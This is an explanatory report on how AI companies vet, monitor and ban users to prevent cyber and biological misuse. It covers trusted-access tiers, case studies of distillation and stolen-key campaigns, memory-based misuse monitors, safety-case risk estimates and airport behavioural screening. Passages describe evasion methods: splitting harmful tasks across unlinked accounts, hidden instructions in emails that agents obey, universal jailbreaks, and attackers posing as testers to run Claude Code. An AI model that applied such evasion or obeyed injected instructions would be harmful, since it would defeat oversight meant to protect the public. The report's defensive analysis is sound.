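The September report describes a larger case, in which Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributes to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to send almost 300,000 requests over ten days. Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, sent more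 than twice as many requests from only 273 accounts, also over ten days.

These campaigns happened after Anthropic started checking identities in April. But Anthropic was checking only some users, so the campaigns show that selective checks left plenty of accounts available. They don't show that requiring a passport from everyone would have done the same. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. It also tries to trace accounts to the organization behind them and act against the whole group, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little.

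Strict enforcement also costs a company revenue. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The figure covers many kinds of violations, so it doesn't measure how much revenue came from malicious customers.

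A lone poisoner has nothing like Alibaba's resources and may find it hard to get a second verified identity. But the networks that serve large companies also sell access to individuals, who don't have to create accounts themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports that this trade continued after Anthropic began requiring photo ID and live selfies from some users. Buyers take a risk, since resellers often save customers' conversations, and some resellers sell them.

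Other offenders use an innocent customer's account. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account, and anyone who steals the key can use the account. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, news media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. In one breach, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for roughly three weeks while attacking other organizations. The keys in both cases came from customers, not from Anthropic's own systems.

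The requests in such an attack appear under the victim's name. If Anthropic flags them and bans the account, it stops the thief but also cuts off a legitimate business, and the police get the wrong party's name. Checking the customer's identity again wouldn't help, because the customer is who it claims to be.

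## How do trusted-access programs judge purpose?

Identity documents don't show what users plan to do, so trusted-access programs ask them and then try to check the answer. In cybersecurity, as with toxins, the request alone often doesn't reveal the purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the company's pilot in February, gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a programmer or an intruder.

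### From application to revocation

Everyone starts with the safeguards that apply to the general public. If these block a user's work, the user can apply for more access by completing a know-your-customer (KYC) check, showing where they work and describing the work. If the company approves, it relaxes its safeguards for that kind of work or gives the user access to a model that ordinary accounts can't use. It continues to monitor the user and can withdraw the access.

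OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approval changed what users could get in May. When a user asked for a demonstration attack on a published software flaw, GPT-5.5 refused by default and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the demonstration but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, built a tool to attack the website and tested it on a practice server.

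That last request didn't show whether the website's owner had agreed to the test. OpenAI had addressed that question, as far as it could, when it approved the user. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as moving from restricting what its models can do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

Approved users still face some limits. OpenAI said in May that it would continue to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. At every level, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits extortion, election interference, the mass destruction of data and any request "with stated malicious intent," though this last rule stops only users who state their intent.

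### The programs in late 2026

OpenAI now calls its cybersecurity program Daybreak. In August it divided the program into two tiers: Blue, for defensive tasks such as analyzing malware, and Red, for advanced testing that includes mounting attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them by default and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, complied with 95.0%. Blue access removed the separate filters around Sol, but Sol's training still led it to refuse nearly all of the requests. Whether a user can get this kind of help therefore depends almost entirely on how OpenAI decides who gets Red access.

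Anthropic had a single level of access until October, when it introduced three. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers as the companies now describe them, along with OpenAI's separate biology program.

| Program | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | Users per organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, but generally not the newest | No stated limit |
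| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses, with a few individuals as exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest models; specialized cyber models | No stated limit |
| OpenAI biology | Organizations | General models for approved life-science work | No stated limit |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
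| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests and the development of attack tools | 75 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

OpenAI requires separate approval for its newest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers used the model to develop working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. OpenAI first admitted a small group of Red customers in November and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. Shao also describes Google's Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails.

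Project Glasswing was Anthropic's earlier and more exclusive program. Roughly 50 partners received Claude Mythos Preview in April to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in June. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into Specialized Access without asking them to apply again. Every tier of the Cyber Verification Program now includes Mythos, so an independent researcher with a paid account can get it with Defense Access.

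The best public figure for the size of OpenAI's program is a planned one. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company was scaling up to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Neither company reports on its program pages how many applicants it has refused or how many approved users have abused their access. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the vetting is strict or whether it works.

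### What counts as evidence of purpose

An individual who wants Defense Access has to verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which leaves little time to investigate whether the description is true.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, offer its services publicly, and employ at least two testers with recognized certificates. It must also supply a recent contract, test report, or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This evidence is hard to fake because inventing all of it would take a year or more.

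A certificate in penetration testing, the practice of breaking into systems with the owner's permission, shows that its holder knows how to break in. It is also weak evidence of good intent, because someone who earns a living by attacking systems lawfully has less need to do it unlawfully and has a career to lose.

Purpose is in one respect easier to judge in cybersecurity than in biology. Whether an attack is legitimate depends mostly on whether the system's owner has agreed to it, and the owner can confirm that. A biologist who asks about a toxin has no owner whose permission would settle the matter. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but that confirmation comes from the applicant, so it is reliable only if the applicant is honest.

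Many grounds for refusal have little to do with an individual's intent. An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several, including a business that isn't mainly defensive, a legal environment in which someone could compel access, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement agencies. These are reasonable concerns about where a capability might end up, but an organization that raises none of them could still employ a criminal.

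Companies also choose users for the good they can do. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" alongside identity, risk and intended use. This is an example of differential access, a strategy of giving defenders powerful tools before attackers get them. A developer promotes low-risk capabilities widely, vets users for riskier ones, and gives the most dangerous ones only to a few defenders whose work protects many others. A bank that moves money for millions of people is a good choice under this strategy, but that doesn't make its employees any more honest than a small firm's.

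In its most restrictive form, differential access lets a few trusted operators run the model and give everyone else only the results. Anthropic allows something similar with separate approval, where a security firm's staff use Claude on a customer's systems and give the customer a finished report. Far fewer people need vetting because the customers have no direct access to the dangerous capability.

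### Comparing activity with the declared purpose

After approving a user, the company can also compare their declared purpose with what they do. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose in *Know Your Scientist* basing access to biological AI tools on this comparison. They argue that software can't reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, so the company should pay more attention to who is designing it.

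Under one proposal, a researcher applies through their university or company, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the project. The AI provider decides which institutions it trusts, and demands more of them for riskier models. It then checks whether the sequences its model generates resemble known pathogens, and watches for patterns that build up over time. A person reviews the case before anyone loses access.

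In one example, two researchers generate similar viral sequences. One is developing an influenza vaccine, which explains the sequences, so a reviewer lets the work continue. The other has declared a project on mitochondrial genomes, the DNA of the structures that supply cells with energy. That project doesn't explain the sequences, so the reviewer escalates the case.

The method works less well once people know about it. In an invented example, a provider has approved 9,500 honest researchers whose projects have nothing to do with viruses, and 1% of them stray into viral sequences for innocent reasons. The provider has also approved ten malicious researchers. If all ten declared unrelated projects, the comparison flags them along with 95 honest people, so about 10% of those flagged are malicious. If eight of the ten instead declared vaccine work, which would explain their use of viral sequences,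 the comparison catches only two, and the malicious share of those flagged falls to about 2%.

Requiring an institution to vouch for applicants makes it harder for them to lie about their purpose. A mitochondrial researcher can type "vaccine development" into a form in a few seconds, but would have trouble persuading a department head who knows what the laboratory does. Vouching does not screen out a malicious person who really does work on vaccines.

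The comparison also depends on how narrowly people describe their work. Almost any sequence fits "biomedical research," but far fewer fit "influenza vaccines." Research changes direction, though, so narrow descriptions produce more false alarms and more paperwork.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* includes parts of this scheme. An applicant organization's purpose must fit its institutional mission, and it may use the program only for the activities in its approved application. It must tell OpenAI if those details change materially. The contract also covers misconduct reporting, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. Feldman and colleagues would go further by making institutions answer for each researcher and letting them sponsor outsiders who have no affiliation.

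*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a scheme that relies more on credentials. The provider sorts knowledge into categories and refuses requests in a sensitive category until the user passes its check. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge requires no check, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Anthropic's program similarly separates fields, so a user approved for cybersecurity still faces the ordinary biology safeguards.

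Wybitul argues that such a system can be a strict improvement if it asks for verification only where the model would otherwise refuse. Honest users can then verify themselves or accept the refusal they would have received anyway. The argument holds for usefulness, but safety can get worse, because a malicious user with the right certificate gets help that the provider used to refuse to everyone. Strict checks can make such users rare, but the provider still has to decide whether the benefit to other users is worth the remaining risk.

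The system's other use is to require verification for questions that models now answer freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The average burden would be small, but most of it would fall on biologists, who might trigger the rule every day.

### The vetted insider

Bruce Ivins is the hardest case for all these programs, because his credentials as a biodefense researcher would have counted in his favor. He worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Ivins had carried out the attack alone. Its case rested largely on a flask of spores in his charge, which the FBI identified as the parent of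 the spores in the letters. He had also spent unusually long evenings alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings, and investigators found his explanations unconvincing.

Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested this evidence. Other people had access to spores from the flask, and some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the material unnoticed. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

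These doubts matter less for judging vetting than they would at a trial, because the letters contained a strain of anthrax that a limited number of laboratories held. If the attacker wasn't Ivins, it was probably someone else with access to one of those laboratories.

Even if the Justice Department was right about Ivins, his identity and employer would have checked out had he applied for trusted access in the summer of 2001. His stated purpose, vaccine research, would have been true, and the Army would presumably have vouched for it. Questions about growing and handling anthrax would have matched that purpose exactly. His late evenings might have looked odd to a monitor, but plenty of scientists work late.

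The US government tightened its vetting after the attacks with a 2002 law that required the FBI to check everyone with access to listed pathogens and toxins. Feldman and colleagues cite the resulting Federal Select Agent Program as a model for AI, because the government decides who is barred and the laboratory controls day-to-day access. The FBI looks for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal record, much as a bank looks for a customer's name on a sanctions list. Ivins kept his access to the laboratory for years after these checks began.

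Since a 2012 rule, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, have also had to assess each person's suitability before and after granting access, and give colleagues a way to report worrying behavior. These requirements might have made a difference in Ivins's case. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts that reviewed his medical records with a court's permission concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the Army could have learned of it by following up on the available information.

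However, the panel knew whose records it was reading. Many people with a psychiatric history never hurt anyone, so a rule that excluded everyone with such a history would mostly exclude harmless people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national personnel reliability program in 2009, partly because there was too little evidence that such programs stop insider threats.

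AI companies leave most of this screening to their customers. Anthropic judges an organization's purpose but relies on the organization to judge its employees. It requires organizations with Red Team or Specialized Access to attest that they carry out background checks, and it lets them add only members of the team named in the application. With Defense Access, an organization's administrator can usually decide which employees to include, and on some plans every user gets the access automatically.

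Keeping the group small reduces the risk of misuse even when nobody can identify the insider. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organizations filled 25 seats each, 5,000 people would have Specialized Access. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one vetted person in 10,000 would misuse it. The chance of at least one such person in the group would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. Among 100,000 people, the expected number would be ten, and at least one would be almost certain. A company might therefore reasonably give its most dangerous capability to a few hundred organizations and not to everyone who can pass the same check.

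### Deterrence and tracing

Feldman and colleagues concede that "no access control system fully solves the insider threat problem," but they argue that vetting doesn't have to detect bad intentions to be useful. People who know that a company has their name, and that their institution will answer for what they do, may decide against misuse. If they go ahead, investigators can find them. Wybitul similarly expects ordinary identity checks to work mainly by deterring people and leaving records for an investigation.

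The anthrax case shows how useful such records could be. The government took almost seven years to prepare charges against Ivins. The FBI spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million. If the attacker had used an AI model under a verified name, investigators could have searched the company's logs for relevant requests. They might have found one that matched a distinctive genetic sequence. In a computer crime, they might find one that matched code left on a victim's machine.

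A log is less helpful if the attacker asked only the questions that colleagues ask every day. Investigators would then have a list of vaccine researchers, which they could probably have compiled without the log. Logs also help only if someone kept them. Anthropic requires data retention in its cyber program, except for some organizations that already have an exemption. In those cases, tracing an attacker would depend largely on the customer's own records.

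Deterrence probably works best on people like penetration testers, who have a salary and a reputation to protect and would mostly be tempted by money. It works worst on someone who expects to die in the attack or is sure of never being caught. Feldman and colleagues think their framework would be strongest against lone actors. That is plausible for outsiders, mainly because a lone outsider would struggle to find an institution willing to vouch for them. A lone insider already has such an institution, so only the fear of exposure is left to stop them.

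Feldman and colleagues would let providers cut off a whole institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a model, and would have providers share lists of those they have excluded. That gives a university a strong reason to vet its researchers carefully, but also a reason not to report a suspicion, since a report could end access for every laboratory on campus. OpenAI's biology contract requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may then suspend or end their access at its sole discretion, so a customer that reports promptly has no assurance of better treatment than one that OpenAI catches.

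## Can patterns of use reveal intent?

After an AI company gives someone access, the best new evidence of their intent is how they use the model. A microbiologist planning to poison a former business partner could pass every identity check and ask only questions that suit her job, so no single question would reveal her intent. But taken together, her questions may fit a poisoning better than they fit her research. Companies that monitor usage look for patterns like this.

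### From a single request to an investigation

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a model that scores each request for risk. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, describes one that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI may withhold an answer while it runs further checks, and the user never sees it if the checks fail. A classifier is therefore fast enough to prevent harm, but it gives the microbiologist's question about a toxin the same score as an identical question from a vaccine researcher.

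A running score for each account takes the user's history into consideration, so ten borderline questions can count for more than one. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to GPT-5. Because one organization may serve thousands of people, OpenAI recommends that it attach a stable code to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the others. OpenAI says it can't currently reverse such a block, and it relies on the organization to stop a blocked person from opening a new account.

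Links between accounts can reveal a project that several accounts share. Each account's score might look ordinary even when the group's requests are alarming when taken together.

Human investigators can add evidence from outside the logs. They could ask the microbiologist's employer what she is working on, or discover that she and her former partner are in a bitter lawsuit. They can also think of innocent explanations that nobody built into the software. But they can examine only a few cases, and they depend on the automated layers to select them. If the classifier rates all the microbiologist's requests as harmless, an investigator will probably never review her case.

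### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose the odds that a user is malicious start at 1 to 100,000, and each of the user's sessions is three times as likely to come from a malicious user as from an honest one. If the sessions are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three:

odds after n sessions = 3ⁿ / 100,000

After one session, the odds that the user has malicious intent are about 1 to 33,000, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from it. After 10 sessions the odds are 0.59 to 1, and after 11 they are about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%.

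This example needs only eleven sessions because all of them look suspicious. Suppose instead that 30% of a malicious user's sessions look suspicious, compared with 10% of an honest user's. A suspicious session still multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by three, but an ordinary one multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A typical malicious user would then need about 75 sessions to reach even odds, and could finish many projects before that.

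It matters even more whether the sessions are independent evidence. If a vaccine researcher's first session looks suspicious because it concerns toxins, the next ten probably will too, for the same reason. Suppose one honest user in 1,000 has a job that makes their sessions look exactly like a poisoner's. If there are 100,000 honest users for every poisoner, 100 of them have such a job. More sessions help to rule out the other 99,900, but not these 100, so the odds that a suspicious user is the poisoner never get better than 1 to 100.

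Spreading activity over several accounts also weakens the inference. If the 11 sessions came from 11 accounts that the company hadn't linked, each account's odds would be only 1 to 33,000. Linking the accounts restores the evidence if they belong to one person, but if they belong to 11 strangers who work on similar things, it wrongly attributes their combined activity to one person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines this problem by keeping the visible requests the same while changing whether a group of accounts belongs to one team or to unrelated users. A monitor that has only the requests can't distinguish the two cases.

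### Experiments on monitors with memory

Dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking parts makes it harder to detect. Several recent studies have tested whether a monitor that keeps track of earlier requests can still detect the task.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) gave a monitor a separate memory for each user. Each memory kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old, and a language model read them together. The researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. The malicious users' requests included parts of dangerous questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer when asked in full.

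They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen malicious case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task. Adding memory required one extra model call. False positives remained a serious problem when harmful requests made up a small share of a malicious user's history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar design, in which a limited memory stores the most informative fragments from different sessions.

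The 2025 study assumed that the company could trace every request to one user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, dropped that assumption. The researchers cite a hacking campaign that Anthropic uncovered by piecing together separate sessions, and they built a monitor that tries to connect requests in this way as they come in. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, and the system groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If the request looks suspicious, or its group contains enough suspicious material, a second language model reads it alongside the group's most suspicious entries and decides whether to refuse it.

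The researchers tested this on 50 attacks in which AI agents worked on hacking exercises through many accounts. They hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations from coding and web tasks.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
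| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Memory also helped the monitor detect attacks about 30% earlier. It added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, because the second model rarely had to run. But an attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have achieved a lot by then.

The false-positive rates are high for a public service. At a rate of 1.47%, a company with ten million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in 147,000 of them. Real traffic probably also contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of memory shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The task was also easier than screening by intent in one respect, because the monitor had to distinguish hacking from ordinary programming,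 whereas an AI company has to distinguish criminal hackers from penetration testers who do the same things with permission.

Six testers who could see how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that early versions kept ambiguous material in a group's memory for too long, which caused many false alarms. A monitor with a shared memory can therefore flag one person because of what someone else asked. The testers also found, to the researchers' surprise, that memory helped catch ordinary attempts to trick the model, because people reused variants of the same trick under different IDs. Such persistence may be better evidence of intent than the requests themselves, since an honest user who is refused has less reason to keep trying under new names.

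A monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. They counted a monitor's first alarm as well timed if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the harm. With a false-positive rate of up to 10%, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful tasks that a user had divided into parts, but the first alarm was well timed in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm might save a victim, but an honest user's work may look the same at that point.

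Many monitors also raised an alarm when the agent had refused to help. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count these alarms as mistakes because the agent did no harm. They may not be mistakes for intent screening, because someone who asks for help with a crime reveals something about their intent even if the agent refuses.

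The benchmark also includes cases in which the user is innocent and the agent follows instructions hidden in an email or web page as if they came from the user. Monitors that judged the agent's latest action in context detected both kinds of misuse well, with AUCs of about 0.95 for divided tasks and 0.99 for hidden instructions. Harmful actions are therefore a good reason to stop the agent, but not enough reason to ban the user, who may be the victim.

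*Magnet* (2026) argues for separating intent from capability entirely and tracking what a user has gradually got the system to produce. A company can establish this more easily than a motive, but can use it only to decide whom to watch more closely, because honest researchers acquire the same capabilities.

### Estimating the risk that remains

No monitor catches everyone, so a company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could argue that it is. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some limit. The one in this paper treats safeguards mainly as a way to make attackers spend more time.

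The developer first pays a red team to attack its safeguards and try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long the team takes. When it would have banned them, it tells them so and adds a time penalty, since an actual ban would interrupt the test. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks, which shows how long a banned user would need to return.

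The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would put up with the delay. If a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, then

annual risk = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards change p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a day when nothing stands in the way, r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

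p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without them

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model and subtracts the risk if the model didn't exist.

Suppose a project takes 100 requests at two a day, and only people who finish it can succeed, each with a 1% chance. (All the numbers here are invented.) The project takes 50 days without safeguards. Getting past the filters adds 30 days and returning after bans adds 50, for a total of 130. Suppose also that 20 people try each year, and that 40% would persist for 50 days but only 5% for 130. Safeguards then cut the expected number of successes from 0.08 a year to 0.01. If there would be 0.005 successes a year without the model, the model with safeguards adds 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years.

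But if 20% of people would persist for 130 days, the model would add 0.035 successes a year, seven times as many. Nobody has measured how long would-be mass murderers persist. Most of the other inputs also depend on judgment, as the table shows.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year and damage per success | Experts' judgment |
| Time people are willing to spend | Experts' judgment |
| Chance of success without AI | Experts' judgment |
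| Chance of success with an unprotected model, and requests per day | Experts' judgment, informed by tests of the model |
| Time needed to evade the filters | Red-team measurements, which the developer extrapolates |
| Time lost to bans | A separate red team's results, which experts adjust for illegal methods |

Clymer and colleagues also list six assumptions behind the calculation. They concede that some are false but think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. For example, one assumption is that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The calculation therefore leaves out the chance that a ban leads to a police visit that ends the attempt, which makes the estimate more cautious.

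Another assumption is that attempts are independent. This would fail if someone published a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, because every attacker could then use it. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the red team working after release. In their simulation, which also uses example numbers, the risk exceeds the limit three months after such a technique appears, so a developer that responds within a month would be in time. This approach works only against slow harmful projects, because if a few requests were enough to cause great harm, the damage could come before the developer responded.

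The example covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it provides little evidence about vetted insiders. The estimate also leaves out the honest users whom the same safeguards would stop, so a company that looked only at this number could always improve it by banning more people.

### Looking for bad intent at airports

The US government has already tried to infer intent from behavior on a large scale. In 2007, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) deployed Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which by 2012 had about 3,000 behavior detection officers at 176 airports. *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated that the program had cost about $900 million by then.

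SPOT worked in stages, like an AI company's monitoring. Officers were trained to recognize 94 signs of stress, fear or deception. They watched the average passenger for less than 30 seconds and assigned points for the signs they saw. If a passenger had enough points, officers searched them and asked some casual questions, which took 13 minutes on average. Officers called the police if the passenger accumulated more points or if they found something such as a forged document.

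GAO found little scientific support for judging passengers' intent from their behavior. In four analyses it reviewed, covering more than 400 studies of deception, people who judged by behavior were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Officers also differed greatly in how often they referred passengers for extra screening. Over two years, some referred no one, while others referred up to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said some of the signs were open to interpretation.

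At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. TSA said that the air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but it rarely learned what became of such cases.

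Terrorists are so rare that a low arrest rate doesn't by itself show that the program failed. The more important question is whether flagged passengers were more likely to be dangerous than others. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, had commissioned a study to test this. Officers screened 23,265 passengers selected for their behavior and 71,589 selected at random. Depending on the measure, SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger.

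The comparison was unfair, which makes that result less impressive. The officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, so they may have searched them less carefully. Passengers selected for their behavior also began the extra screening with more points, so it took less to get them referred to the police and possibly arrested. And passengers counted as "high-risk" if they had a forged document or a prohibited item, or if the police arrested them. Finding such people doesn't establish that the same signs would reveal a terrorist.

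The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. TSA maintained that the study's limitations weren't serious enough to overturn its conclusion that SPOT was "substantially better" than random screening. The department also argued that much of the research on lying didn't apply to airports, and that SPOT looked for fear and stress to choose people for extra screening, not to identify liars or terrorists. GAO answered that the research included high-stakes settings, such as police interviews with an accused murderer, and that TSA had described the goal in its own plan as finding people who intended harm.

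TSA cut the number of officers in the program from about 3,100 to 2,600, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*. It also shortened its list of signs to 36, but the evidence for them hardly improved. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) examined the 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list and found valid support in only three, which covered eight of the 36 signs. Most of the rest were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and similar material. TSA kept a smaller version of the program and by January 2019 had trained 2,541 of its roughly 43,000 screeners in the revised method, according to HSToday.

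AI companies have better evidence than a passenger's nervousness. A request for technical help is part of carrying out a plan, and a second reviewer can use the log to check the first one's judgment. Companies can also run a fairer comparison than the one at the airports by mixing flagged accounts with randomly chosen ones and not telling reviewers which are which. That would show whether flagged accounts are more likely than random ones to involve common offenses such as fraud. It would reveal almost nothing about which very rare offenses the monitor misses. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 accounts has only about a 10% chance of including one.

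## What have AI companies caught and missed?

Random checks would almost never find the rarest offenders, so most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from cases that companies chose to publish. Other cases became public only because investigators found the chats after a crime.

### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published collection of cases comes from Anthropic's investigators. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking and related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activity they knew well enough to classify under ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, so the sample isn't random even among banned hackers.

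Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's threat profile, which includes intent and skill, with Claude's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, so that one missing component doesn't reduce the score to zero.

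Suppose each component is scored from 0 to 10. A beginner experimenting with a coding agent who accidentally produces a program that could spread from computer to computer might score 0 for intent, 9 for Claude's contribution and 8 for potential impact. Multiplying these scores gives 0, while adding them gives 17 out of 30. Someone who has deliberately built working malware but has no known victim yet would also score 0 under multiplication, although that is the best time to catch them. Adding therefore suits a company deciding what to investigate. It suits decisions about punishment less well, because a user with no malicious intent can still score high.

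Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more, and they did find more work inside victims' networks. But they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also includes only well-documented accounts, so a change in what investigators looked for could have changed the percentage even if attackers behaved the same. For the same reason, the study can't establish that the number of attackers is growing.

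Skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, so that they weren't comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the remaining components. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in those components. The number of techniques an account used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

This fits Amodei's fear that AI will let people do harm without personal skill. But everyone in the sample had done enough to get banned, so it probably includes few novices who achieved nothing. That could make skill look less important than it is among all would-be attackers. The rest of the score is also Anthropic's own rating, not a measurement of damage.

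The riskiest users stood out by what they asked Claude to do. Most accounts (69%) used it to develop tools, usually malware. Only 54 used it to move between computers inside a network, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Looking for this activity can help spot serious attacks, but penetration testers also move through networks.

### Attackers who claimed to be testers

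Attackers exploited this similarity by posing as security testers in a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and suspected was state-sponsored. They set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out successive stages of an attack largely on its own, and broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

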